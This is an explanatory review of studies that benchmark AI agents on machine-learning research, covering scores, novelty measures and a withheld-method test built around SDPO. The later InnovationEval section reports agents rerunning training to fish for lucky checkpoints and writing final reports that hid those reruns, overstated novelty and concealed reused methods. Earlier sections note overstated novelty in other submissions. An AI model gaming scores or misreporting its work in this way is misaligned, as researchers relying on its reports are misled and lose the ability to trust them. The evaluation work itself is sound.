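The main table covers five language models, with scores multiplied by 100. The first-test score is the result of the agent's first proposal, and the final score is the result it submitted. The last column lists the areas where the final average exceeded that of the best human baselines.

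| Method | First test | Final | Areas ahead of the human baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human baselines | – | 42.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | robotics, optimization |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | language models, optimization, deep learning |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | optimization |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | none |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | none |

Every agent gained between 6.7 and 8.4 points after its first test. Some of the gain comes from learning from the results, and some probably comes from choosing the best of up to three attempts. Opus 4.6 still finished 6.6 points behind the human baselines.

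The agents did best in optimization, where Opus 4.6 averaged 50.1 and the human baselines 41.3. Some tasks in that area are close to tuning. In one, the agent selects from supported methods and adjusts their settings. In another, it can change only the initial weights, the training data and the settings of a standard optimizer. The agents trailed in AI for science, where the best agent averaged 34.4 and the human baselines 43.3. Gemini's lead in language models was only 0.1 points, effectively a tie.

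The human figure is below 50 mainly because different baselines are best in different settings. A method that scores 0.5 in two settings and 0.3 in a third gets 0.42 for the task. An agent could beat it by scoring 0.45 in all three, without improving on the best known result in any of them. Passing 42.6 would therefore mean agents had matched the best single human methods for consistency across settings. They would have to score above 50 across a task's settings to show that they had advanced the state of the art.

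These results cover models available in spring 2026, and Lyu and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard for later entries. They ran ten more models on MLS-Bench-Lite, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Each agent had eight actions and a single test, and a crash during the test ended the attempt without a usable result. These scores depend heavily on whether the agent's code works the first time, and they are comparable only with other first-test scores.

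### Inventing and tuning

Lyu and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for engineering improvements instead of a new algorithm, on four tasks involving stock returns, long-range forecasting, graphs and image networks. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well with either prompt. The other models did better with the engineering prompt, especially after several rounds. Lyu and colleagues say in their abstract that agents find tuning easier than invention, but this experiment supports that only for the weaker models.

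It is also unclear how much the stronger models changed their approach. Agents can tune their code even when the prompt forbids it, because the score depends only on performance. In a task on training language models to run with low-precision weights, the editable code includes the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training steps. The experts who read the submissions found that Opus 4.6 preferred careful tuning to structural changes, so it may have done much the same work under both prompts. A high score on MLS-Bench is better evidence of a good method than a high score on Autoresearch, but it could still come from tuning.

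A separate experiment removed the limit on the number of parameters for four vision and reinforcement learning tasks. Average scores did not consistently rise, but some agents beat the best human baseline by building larger networks. The limit is necessary because an agent that beats the baseline this way has not found a better method.

Letting agents edit more of the code did not help. They often changed code unrelated to the problem, and the resulting errors lowered their scores. This supports the decision to keep the scope narrow for current models, though more capable models might make better use of the extra freedom.

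Lyu and colleagues also marked one setting in each task as unusually different from the others. Most agents, especially the stronger ones, did worse in this setting at first, but the difference had shrunk by the final submission. Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvements generalize, which is fair where the setting was hidden. If the agent could see its score there while it worked, it may instead have adjusted its method to suit that setting.

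### More attempts, compute and reading

Twenty actions and three tests are very few for research. ASI-ARCH needed 1,773 small experiments to redesign one type of attention. Lyu and colleagues therefore gave Gemini 3.1 Pro larger budgets on six tasks that run quickly. The model either made 16 separate attempts with one test each or worked on a single solution for up to 50 actions and 16 tests. Both approaches often raised the best score on the simpler tasks, but the gains soon leveled off. On a harder deep learning task, the extra attempts never reached the best human baseline.

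These results weaken the objection that the standard budget is too small, but they don't rule it out. They come from one language model and six tasks, including the one in which the agent mostly selects and tunes a method. Sixteen tests are also far fewer than a research group would run on a serious idea.

A third version used OpenEvolve, the program-evolving system from the comparison with ASI-ARCH. It made up to 160 calls to the language model and received results for two of the three settings. Its score in those two settings held steady or improved, while its score in the hidden one fell. The same thing happened when Lyu and colleagues used test results to train the weights of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on two tasks. More search seems to fit the code to the visible settings, so a long search needs either a hidden setting or a wide variety of visible ones.

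In another experiment, agents decided how to use their computing power. The five tasks involved training language models, and an agent could normally test its method on three full runs of a model with 345 million parameters. Lyu and colleagues converted the first two runs into a budget, measured as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. The agent could divide this budget among up to 20 tests with models of 51, 124, 199 or 345 million parameters. The budget was enough to train the smallest model 13 times, each time on as much text as in a full run.

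Four of the five agents scored lower when they had more choice over their experiments. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget, while Opus 4.6 used a lot and did worse. An agent could have reproduced the usual procedure with two full runs, so the lower scores suggest that the agents chose their experiments poorly. Planning small experiments is hard for people too, as the search for a good proxy in Composer showed. The five tasks can't establish which agent plans best.

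On nine tasks, Lyu and colleagues gave agents web search, detailed derivations from the baseline papers, or background from textbooks and theoretical work. The gains were generally modest, with stronger models benefiting more. Another round of testing and revision helped at least as much. The modest gains suggest that banning web search did not hold the agents back much, perhaps because the code in the prompt already contained most of what they needed.

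### What the agents submitted

Lyu and colleagues found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines and presented the result as new. When an agent did introduce a new mechanism, it usually gave no reason why the mechanism should help. GPT-5.4 had the most structurally different ideas but overstated their novelty. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the boldest changes, and Opus 4.6 wrote the cleanest code. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus tended to describe a search for better settings as a discovery. Lyu and colleagues read the agents' work themselves and discuss selected examples by model name, so these descriptions are less reliable than a blind review would be.

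Two submissions to a robot-planning task show how much the score can depend on execution. The planner starts with a noisy path for the robot and removes the noise in steps. Existing methods steer it toward high-reward paths either by using a separate network to rate paths or by giving the planner a target reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both combined the two methods. Gemini's careful version had the best result of any agent on the task. GPT-5.4 added several more features, and its version was less stable than the baseline it was meant to improve.

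In the task on low-precision weights, GPT-5.4 trained a model with a learned scale for rounding its weights. The final evaluation replaced that scale with a newly calculated one, which removed much of the benefit. The experts could not tell whether the idea was bad or the evaluation had made a good idea look bad. Testing the same trained weights with both scales would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the agent did not do this.

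Lyu and colleagues also measured how closely each submission's code resembled each baseline. They used the same kind of overlap measure as Khalid and colleagues' novelty filter, but with single tokens and runs of three. They then averaged the baselines' scores, giving more weight to baselines with more similar code:

$$q = \frac{\sum_i s_i \beta_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the similarity to baseline *i* and βᵢ is that baseline's score. Suppose two baselines score 0.5 and 0.2. A submission with a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second has a *q* of 0.43. If the similarities were swapped, *q* would be 0.28.

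Submissions with a higher *q* tended to score higher for all five models, and the trend was statistically significant for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Lyu and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more likely to imitate strong baselines than to explore. That fits the experts' observations, but the correlation would also appear if agents built useful additions on top of the best baseline. The lack of a significant trend for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't prove that they were more original.

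### A fair comparison with people

The human baselines have a large advantage because they are the methods that survived years of research, and the many ideas that failed are not in the benchmark. Suppose the quality of human and agent ideas followed the same bell curve. The best of 100 ideas would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of three only about 0.85. An agent with three tests could therefore trail the human record even if its typical idea were as good as a typical researcher's.

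Lyu and colleagues ask whether agents can improve on existing methods, so the best known methods are the right comparison. The agents start with those methods' code and don't have to repeat the years of work behind it. A direct comparison of ability would require human researchers to attempt the same tasks with the same code and number of tests, so the 6.6-point gap doesn't measure how agents and researchers differ in ability.

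Lyu and colleagues set the narrow editable scope by what known methods need, so an agent may be unable to submit an idea that requires a change elsewhere in the program. This would probably rule out some important inventions. For example, a new normalization layer might work only if the world model is trained differently, and the agent can't change that training.

At least one task leaves almost no room for a new method. The goal is to make a robot's control program generate actions in fewer steps, and the agent is meant to change only the solver and the number of steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a published solver and reduced the steps from ten to three, which the experts called the expected outcome of such a narrow scope. GPT-5.4 wrote a more elaborate scheme that also changed how the program trains, and the experts objected that this violated the spirit of the task's limits. By the definitions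 used here, this is a composition task, even though MLS-Bench is a benchmark for new methods.

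## Measuring how far agents' methods lie from human ones

Lyu and colleagues had experts read the code of submissions to MLS-Bench to judge how original they were. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead divided human methods for six machine learning tasks into standard parts, did the same for methods that agents had written, and counted the parts that differed. The count is separate from the performance score, so it can show whether a good result came from an unusual method.

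Almost half of the agents' methods matched a human method in every part, and most of the rest were close to one. The paper's full title includes the question of whether this is innovation or imitation. The results show that agents mostly work with familiar parts, but they aren't enough to establish that this is imitation or that agents are less original than human researchers.

### How a method becomes a list of choices

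Yang and colleagues collected 327 human reference entries, between 24 and 81 for each task, with papers and available code. Language models wrote a structured description of each method, relying mainly on its code. The models then compared the descriptions for each task and grouped operations that do the same job into modules. For example, the loss function might be one module, and its choices would be the loss functions people have used. The models also recorded which modules pass data to which others.

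Human experts reviewed this set of modules and choices, called a design space, and sent back corrections until they were satisfied. Language models then gave every human and agent method a coordinate, a list with one choice for each module. The experts checked a sample of the agents' coordinates against the code that had run, and any systematic mistakes they found were corrected in every affected method. One wrong entry in a coordinate can make an exact match look like a difference of one module, and the paper gives no error rate for assigning coordinates.

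The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. An agent's method *a* gets its distance to the nearest method *h* in the human collection *H*:

$$d(a, H) = \min_{h \in H} \sum_{v} \mathbb{1}\left[x_v(a) \neq x_v(h)\right]$$

Here *x*ᵥ is the choice at module *v*, and the term in the sum is 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they don't. The table shows an invented example with five modules, for a program that identifies birds in photographs.

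| Module | Human method A | Human method B | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | vision transformer | convolutional network | vision transformer |
| Focus on parts of the bird | learned | none | none |
| Loss function | cross-entropy | contrastive | contrastive |
| Changes to training images | random crops | blended pairs | random crops |
| Final prediction | one model | one model | average of five models |

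The agent's method differs from A in three choices (the focus on parts, the loss and the final prediction) and from B in three (the network, the image changes and the final prediction). Its distance is therefore 3, although four of its five choices came from A or B. If a third human method, otherwise quite different, had also averaged five models, all five choices would already appear in human methods and the distance would still be 3. An agent that copied A but invented a new loss function would have a distance of only 1.

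Distance therefore doesn't measure invention, and Yang and colleagues also report how many of the agents' choices were absent from the human collection. If such a choice fits an existing module, they add it to that module's list. They class a method as outside the design space only if the modules can't describe it. The 96.8% of agents' methods that the abstract places within "human-derived algorithmic design spaces" may therefore include new choices. An agent could invent a new option for all five modules in the example, and its method would still count as inside.

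### Ten results at the human level

Five of the six agents were general coding tools. Three of these were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2, and the other two were Codex with GPT-5.5 and Gemini CLI with Gemini Flash 3.5. The sixth agent was MLEvolve, also with GPT-5.5. Every agent attempted every task once with the human papers and code supplied and once without them, which makes 72 configurations. Each had up to 24 hours on one V100, an older GPU, and could submit up to ten solutions for scoring.

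The table compares the best human result in the collection with the best result from any agent. Lower is better for the two forecasting tasks.

| Task | Human references | Best human result | Best agent result | Configurations at human level, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011, bird species | 44 | 0.9310 | 0.9355 | 1 |
| GoEmotions, emotions in text | 24 | 0.5518 | 0.5635 | 8 |
| ogbn-arxiv, nodes in a graph | 81 | 0.7803 | 0.7709 | 0 |
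| ogbl-ppa, links in a graph | 27 | 0.7655 | 0.6488 | 0 |
| ETTh1, forecasting | 76 | 0.3748 | 0.5047 | 0 |
| Weather, forecasting | 75 | 0.2170 | 0.2070 | 1 |

Ten agent configurations matched or beat the human state of the art, eight of them on GoEmotions. None did so on more than two tasks, and on ETTh1 the best agent's error was 35% higher than that of the human state of the art.

The best method in each of the ten successful configurations used an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. This is a standard way to gain some accuracy by using more computation. The winning margins on GoEmotions ran from 0.3 to 1.2 points, which an ensemble alone could plausibly produce. A fairer test would also build an ensemble from the best human method. The agents also received a score for each submission, and Yang and colleagues report the best one, so part of a narrow win could be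 luck.

The supplied papers and code made little difference to scores, which were better with them in 20 of the 36 matched pairs, worse in 15 and unchanged in one. The agents opened only 5.4% of the references and consulted one of the top three methods for the task in just eight of the 36 configurations. All the agents except MLEvolve could also search the internet, but they looked for existing methods in only two of 60 configurations. They seem to have relied on what the language models had learned in training.

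### How close the methods were

Of the solutions agents submitted, 45.3% had the same coordinate as at least one human method, and another 28.4% differed from the nearest human method in a single module. Only 3.2% (23 solutions) fell outside the design space. Among the rest, 95.3% of the individual choices already appeared in the human collection.

So many exact matches would be very unlikely if agents had chosen at random. With five modules and four choices in each, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 possible coordinates, and 44 human methods could cover at most 4.3% of them. The agents preferred combinations that people had already used. They also returned to the same few designs. A configuration could submit ten solutions, but the median number of different coordinates per configuration was 3.5.

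None of the 23 solutions outside the space ranked in the top quarter for its task. If they had been as good as the others, about six would have ranked that high on average, and the chance of none doing so would be roughly 1 in 750. That calculation treats the solutions as independent, which they aren't, because one agent can submit several versions of the same idea. On five of the six tasks, the best agent solution was within one module of a human method. On the sixth, Weather, the solution that beat the human record differed from its nearest human method in three modules.

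MLEvolve's solutions differed most from human methods. Only 16.4% were within one module of a human method, compared with between 68.1% and 98.8% for the other agents, and 57.2% differed in at least three modules. MLEvolve also had the worst ranks overall. Among the 12 agent configurations and the human record, its average place was 12th with references and 10th without them.

Codex used the same language model as MLEvolve but stayed much closer to human methods, so MLEvolve's scaffold probably caused most of the difference. One possible reason is the list of models that Du and colleagues compiled for MLEvolve, partly from competition websites. A program that resembles a data science competition entry could differ from academic methods in several modules without containing anything new. MLEvolve's poor ranks here don't contradict its 65.3% medal rate on MLE-bench, because it achieved that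 rate with a different language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Whether recombining means imitating

Mega combined two standard parts, a moving average and attention, yet its creators reasonably published it as a new method. In a design space with separate modules for the two parts, Mega might count as a combination of familiar choices. Much human research recombines known parts in this way, so finding that agents do the same does not show that they merely imitate.

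The exact matches are stronger evidence of imitation, but the coordinates omit hyperparameters and minor differences in code, because Yang and colleagues want to compare algorithms. This avoids a weakness of Khalid and colleagues' filter, which could count a network as new when only its variables had been renamed. However, two methods with the same coordinate can still perform very differently, and the omitted details may account for the difference. AgentNAS's network for Darcy Flow, for example, lost its lead when only the training recipe changed.

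The distance also depends on the size of the modules. If a design space has a single module for the whole network, replacing attention with a new mechanism adds 1 to the distance, as does switching from one familiar loss function to another. If the network is split into ten modules, the same new mechanism might add several. The paper does not give the number of modules for each task, so it is hard to tell how similar two methods with a distance of 1 are.

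The 45.3% also covers every submission, including early ones, and agents may sensibly begin with a standard method to get a score to improve on. The human methods, like the baselines in MLS-Bench, are finished work, so the agents' successful solutions are a better comparison. These were somewhat less conventional. In the best methods of the ten configurations that reached the human level, 12% of the choices were new to the collection, compared with 4.7% overall. Most of those ten are on GoEmotions, so the difference could be specific to that task.

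An agent trying to get the best score from ten submissions also has good reason to use methods known to work, because a new mechanism would probably need several attempts before it beat an old one. The results show what agents do under these conditions, and agents might behave differently on a task that rewarded originality.

Calling a match between an agent's method and a human one "imitation" implies that the agent took the method from human work. The agents rarely opened a paper, so they either remembered the methods from training or arrived at the same choices independently. Memory is the more likely explanation for well-known methods, but we can't confirm it from a method's coordinates, which would be the same in either case.

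### Novelty scores from a language model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, had a language model judge novelty directly. Their benchmark has 18 tasks from competitions and classic optimization problems, of which they used ten in their main experiment. A coding agent first summarizes each solution in words and pseudocode. GPT-5 then compares the agent's solution *s* with a known solution *h* in six respects, such as the theoretical basis, the model and the preparation of the data. For each it gives a difference *d*ₖ from 0 to 4, and the novelty score is the rescaled total for the most similar known solution:

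$$N(s) = \min_{h} \; \frac{100}{24} \sum_{k=1}^{6} d_k(s, h)$$

The score compares solutions in six respects, including the choice of software libraries and the way the data is split for testing. A difference of 2 in every respect gives a score of 50, while a completely different theoretical basis with everything else the same gives only 17. A solution can therefore score high through many ordinary differences, and one important idea may barely raise the score.

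Zhang and colleagues tested three scaffolds, MLAB, CodeAct and AIDE, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.1. None of them beat the best human solution on any task, and on two tasks none produced a valid answer. The valid answers had an average novelty between 47 and 57.

CodeAct produced both the most novel solution and the one closest to the human record, but on different tasks. In a competition to classify images of cells, its novelty was 83, but it scored about 0.1 where the best human entry scored 99.8. In packing circles into a square, it scored 2.627 against the human 2.635, with a novelty of only 25. A program that doesn't work may well look different from programs that do, so Zhang and colleagues are right that novelty only matters when performance is also good.

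They also asked AIDE for more innovative solutions on three tasks. Its performance fell on all three, while its novelty rose on two and dropped from 71 to 50 on the other. This test is too small to show a general trade-off, but it shows that asking for novelty doesn't reliably produce it.

Yang and colleagues object that a language model's judgment of novelty can be biased and inconsistent. The evidence for the judge's reliability is encouraging but limited. On 50 sets of short programs, the judge gave an average distance of 1.0 to versions with only cosmetic changes and 9.8 to versions with a different algorithm or implementation. People rated eight of these sets, and in six they agreed with the judge about which version was more novel. Researchers rated three sets of published machine learning methods and agreed with the judge on all three.

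Pairs of published methods that took the same general approach, such as the image-learning methods SimCLR and MoCo, had an average distance of 48, while pairs with different approaches averaged 65. The agents' average novelty of 47 to 57 is therefore closer to what one would expect from another method of a familiar kind, although the comparison is very rough because it uses only three pairs of each sort.

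Even so, the agents look more original on InnoGym than in the study of design spaces, probably in part because InnoGym compares them with fewer human methods. Its ten tasks have between two and five known solutions each, and the nearest of 81 methods will usually be closer than the nearest of three. An agent's solution could lose most of its measured novelty if someone added a paper with a similar method to the collection.

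### One novel policy in computer hardware

Agents showed a similar preference for known ideas when designing computer hardware. In *ArchEval*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 20 design problems, such as how a processor should manage its memory, and tested their designs in simulators. They posed each problem in three ways: with a ready-made program for running and scoring designs, with only the simulator's source code, and with no simulator.

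Six of the problems required agents to write code for a mechanism. Four agents in three settings produced 72 submissions to these problems. Wang and colleagues counted a design as novel only if it did more than combine up to three known policies and tune them, and one submission met this standard.

The design came from Codex with GPT-5.5, which had to write a rule for what a cache discards. A cache is a small, fast memory that must discard something whenever it is full. The usual baseline discards whatever the processor has gone longest without using. The agent's rule instead combined several memory addresses and the current instruction into a number, which it used to make an effectively random choice. The agent also added two rules of its own, one of which protected part of the cache in busy areas. The design reached 0.91 times the baseline's performance. Random replacement is an old policy,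 so even this design is perhaps less novel than its label suggests.

The label came from Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the four contestants, and each agent made only one run per problem and setting. This is weak evidence for a precise rate of novelty. The broader finding is better supported because other researchers have reported the same pattern. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort 252 solutions to AI development tasks into eight categories, based on the code changes and the agents' notes. Most solutions combined established techniques. In the rare novel ones, the agent had an insight about the task and used familiar components in an unexpected way, but did not invent new ones.

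Combining known ideas worked well in hardware design. When agents could repeatedly test designs in the ready-made program, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.74 times the baseline's performance across all 20 problems. Wang and colleagues point out that good designs often reuse a known idea in the right place.

The experiments without a simulator suggest why agents keep to familiar mechanisms. The agents had to predict how well their own designs would perform, and their typical error was between 81% and 99%, depending on the agent. Nineteen designs that agents expected to beat the baseline did worse than it. A designer who can't tell good new ideas from bad ones does better with an old idea that others have tested. If this explanation is right, agents could try more unfamiliar mechanisms as their predictions improve, or when they can run many more experiments.

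### The missing comparison with people

Yang and colleagues measured how far agents' methods were from human ones, but not how far new human methods were from earlier human ones, so their results don't show that agents are less original than people. If 40% of new human methods had the same coordinate as an earlier one, the agents' 45.3% would be ordinary. If only 5% did, the agents would be far more conventional than the people who publish in these fields.

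Every human method already has a coordinate, so most of the work for this comparison is done. Researchers could sort the 327 entries by publication date and measure each one's distance from the nearest earlier entry. A better approach would be to rebuild the design spaces from the older methods alone, then add the newer human methods and the agents' methods in the same way. The present spaces were built to fit all the human methods, so hardly any human method could fall outside them.

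Published papers would still have an advantage, since reviewers expect something new while the agents only had to get a good score. A closer comparison would be with people who worked on the same tasks for 24 hours, with the same GPU and ten submissions.

InnoGym allows a partial comparison with humans. Zhang and colleagues report the average distance between the human solutions to each task, as scored by the same judge. Across the eight tasks with valid agent solutions, the mean of these averages is 65, which is higher than the agents' average novelty. But an agent's novelty is its distance from the nearest human solution, which is naturally smaller than an average distance. In five of the 18 cases with a valid solution, the agent's solution was further from the nearest human one than the human solutions were from one another on average. Agents can therefore be as unusual as people on this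 measure, but all five solutions performed far worse than the best human one, so they are poor evidence of useful originality.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses a more direct design, comparing 30 ideas from people about unwanted behavior in AI systems with ideas from research agents. The judges, which are AI agents with web search, rate both groups on the same scales and must name the earlier papers they used for comparison. One scale measures how much an idea differs from published work. The other measures how surprising the idea would be to a researcher who knew that work, since an idea can be unlike anything published and still be obvious.

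## Rediscovering a method the agent has not seen: InnovationEval and ResearchGym

Yang and colleagues needed 327 human entries to measure how unusual agents' methods were, and Zhang and colleagues relied on a language model's judgment. Other researchers compare agents with people by way of a discovery that people have already made. They pick a method published after the agent's language model finished training, remove it from the code, and ask the agent to improve on the older methods that remain. As in MLRC-Bench, the score can then be the share of the human gain that the agent achieves:

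$$\text{share of human gain} = \frac{x_{\text{agent}} - x_{\text{old}}}{x_{\text{human}} - x_{\text{old}}}$$

Here *x*_old is the result of the older method, *x*_human is that of the withheld method, and *x*_agent is that of the agent's method. The agent doesn't have to find the same idea, because any method that works as well gets full marks. It also can't score by remembering the withheld method if it has never seen that method. Lyu and colleagues took the opposite approach to memory in MLS-Bench, by giving agents the code of the strongest known methods.

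InnovationEval, from the research organization Epoch AI, has used one withheld method so far and gives agents a lot of computing power to look for an alternative. ResearchGym has five withheld methods and much smaller budgets.

### The method that Epoch withheld

Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. SDPO is a method for post-training, the stage in which developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on particular skills. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the kind of answer that succeeded more likely. In programming, an answer usually succeeds if the model's program passes a set of tests.

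In a standard method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Each answer *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ, and its advantage is the reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)$$

Suppose two of eight programs pass and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the passing programs have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training makes every token of a passing program more likely and every token of a failing one less likely. A program that fails because of one wrong character therefore gets −0.25 on all its tokens, including the hundreds that are correct. If all eight programs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

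A failed program usually produces an error message, which may give the line where it crashed and the input that caused the crash. In SDPO, the model first writes its answer without help, as in GRPO. It then receives the problem again, along with a successful answer from the same group or, if there was none, the error message. Without writing a new answer, it recalculates how likely each token of its original answer would be given this extra information. Hübotter and colleagues call the model in this second role the self-teacher, and training moves the original model's probabilities toward the self-teacher's.

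Each possible token *y* at position *t* gets its own advantage:

$$A_t(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here π is the model's probability for the token, *x* is the problem, *f* is the feedback and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the answer up to that position. The top and bottom of the fraction differ only in the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*. It wrote one that counted up to and including *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The self-teacher disagreed with the original answer only at the few tokens where the mistake was. If the code that adds 1 had a probability of 0.9 before the feedback and 0.2 after it, its advantage would be log(0.2/0.9), or −1.5. A token whose probability stayed the same would have an advantage of zero.

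The extra step takes little time, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once but has to write a new answer one token at a time. Hübotter and colleagues also kept training stable by having the self-teacher's weights follow the model's only gradually and by using a symmetric measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

SDPO largely combines known techniques. Distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predictions, is old, and so is giving a model feedback in its prompt. The teacher is usually a stronger model, and SDPO's new idea was to use the same model, given more information, as the teacher. A programmer can add SDPO to an existing GRPO program with little code, mainly by replacing the advantages. The human standard in InnovationEval is therefore the kind of new combination that agents also try to make.

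### How large the human gain is

Hübotter and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems. SDPO also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. They then tested tasks whose only feedback is whether the answer was right, so the self-teacher had to rely on successful answers from the same group. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, within five hours of training. The GRPO columns give the better of the two versions tested.

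| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 57.5 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO's gain was 22.5 points for Olmo on chemistry, but on biology it did worse than GRPO with both models. Hübotter and colleagues report an average over all these tasks of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. An agent's share of the human gain is easy to interpret when the human gain is 22.5 points. When it is 0.8 points, as for Qwen on tool use, a small random change in the agent's result can change the share greatly.

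### Two agents with 3,000 GPU-hours each

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first results of InnovationEval. They tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen SDPO. Each agent had to develop a new post-training technique that scored better than a strong baseline. It started from an existing codebase and had no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run and interpret the experiments, and decide when to stop.

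Each agent could use 3,000 GPU-hours, which cost thousands of dollars. Each of Hübotter and colleagues' runs on the science tasks used four GPUs for about six hours, or 24 GPU-hours, so an agent with similar hardware could have made about 125 such runs. A shortage of experiments is therefore a much less likely explanation for a poor result here than on MLS-Bench, where an agent gets three tests.

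Only one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved the main scores, and it seems to have copied its method from earlier methods it had access to. On a generous assessment, Owen and Bye credit the method with 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower. When they compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the share fell to 15%.

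Slower training can make such a difference. Suppose the baseline reaches 40% accuracy and SDPO reaches 50% in the same time. After the same number of training steps as the baseline, the agent's method reaches 43.5%, which is 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But each of its steps takes longer, so when the baseline finishes, the agent's method is still partway through its run and has reached only 41.5%, or 15% of the gain.

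The 15% figure is the better summary, because developers pay for GPU time and SDPO adds little of it. The same problem arose with the ASI-ARCH networks, which also trained more slowly than the design they replaced. The 35% figure would matter more if the slowdown came from inefficient code that was easy to speed up. The difference between the two is small in absolute terms. If the full gain were the 7.6 points that SDPO achieved on LiveCodeBench, 35% would be 2.7 points and 15% would be 1.1.

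Neither figure measures invention. A higher score would have been better evidence of invention, because a copied method is unlikely to match a real advance over a strong baseline. But the score was only 15%, so Owen and Bye had to read the agent's work to find out where the improvement came from.

### Fishing for a better score

Fable 5 also claimed an improvement, but Owen and Bye discarded it because the agent's technique did not improve performance. When its ideas didn't work, the agent repeated nearly identical training runs and took advantage of the random differences between them. It described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). GPT-5.6 Sol also did this, and Owen and Bye excluded the part of its gain that came from these repeated runs.

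When the human method's gain is small, an agent can match a sizable share of it by rerunning an unchanged method and keeping the best result. Suppose that repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of ten runs will then average about 0.8 points more than a typical run. If the human method gained 3.6 points, that is about a fifth of the gain, which is more than the 15% that Sol achieved with its method.

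Training ten models and keeping the best is reasonable if the only goal is a good model. To show that a method was better, the agents could have given the baseline the same number of runs or retrained the winning model with new random seeds. Both agents had enough computing power to do this.

Records of their work show that both agents recognized the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Owen and Bye think this is probably reward hacking, which means pursuing a score in a way that defeats its purpose. They say it's unclear how much the agents intended to cheat and how much they were confused or acting incoherently.

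The agents' final reports were also misleading. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Both described their techniques in detail, although the techniques had little effect. They barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their reasoning showed they had based a method on it. According to Owen and Bye, the statements were not directly untrue, but they left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

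Anyone relying on the two reports would have concluded that both agents had succeeded. The researchers had to check every result, which removes some of the benefit of having an agent do the work. Experts also found overstated novelty in several MLS-Bench submissions, so the problem isn't specific to InnovationEval. The bigger budget may make it worse, since an agent that can run many experiments has more chance results to choose from.

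### Agents that knew the answer

Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models while Epoch was finishing the study. The training data for these models probably included the SDPO paper, and the models showed signs of having memorized its details. Owen and Bye therefore couldn't test whether these models could invent a comparable method, but they ran them anyway to see whether they could implement an idea they already knew.

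GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent. It derived its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its account didn't mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments with bad results. It presented a different change as its main contribution, but that change added little to its score.

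In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave the text of the paper to Fable 5, which had not seen it in training. None of these agents did as well as the original SDPO, whether they had memorized the method or been given the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them.

This result is surprising because the method requires only small changes to an existing program. One possible reason is that a first version of SDPO can fail even when the idea is right, which would fit with the two changes that Hübotter and colleagues made for stability. Fable 5.1 may have tested a plain version, gotten a bad result and dropped the idea, a mistake that human researchers also make, but this is only a guess.

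The agent's score with the paper supplied is also a better standard for judging its score on the original task. Suppose an agent reaches 60% of the human gain with the paper and 15% without it. The lack of a good idea then accounts for 45 percentage points of the shortfall, and faulty execution accounts for the other 40. If the agent reached only 20% with the paper, an excellent idea of its own might not have helped it much, so the 15% would be weak evidence of how well it can invent.

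### Five papers with the method removed

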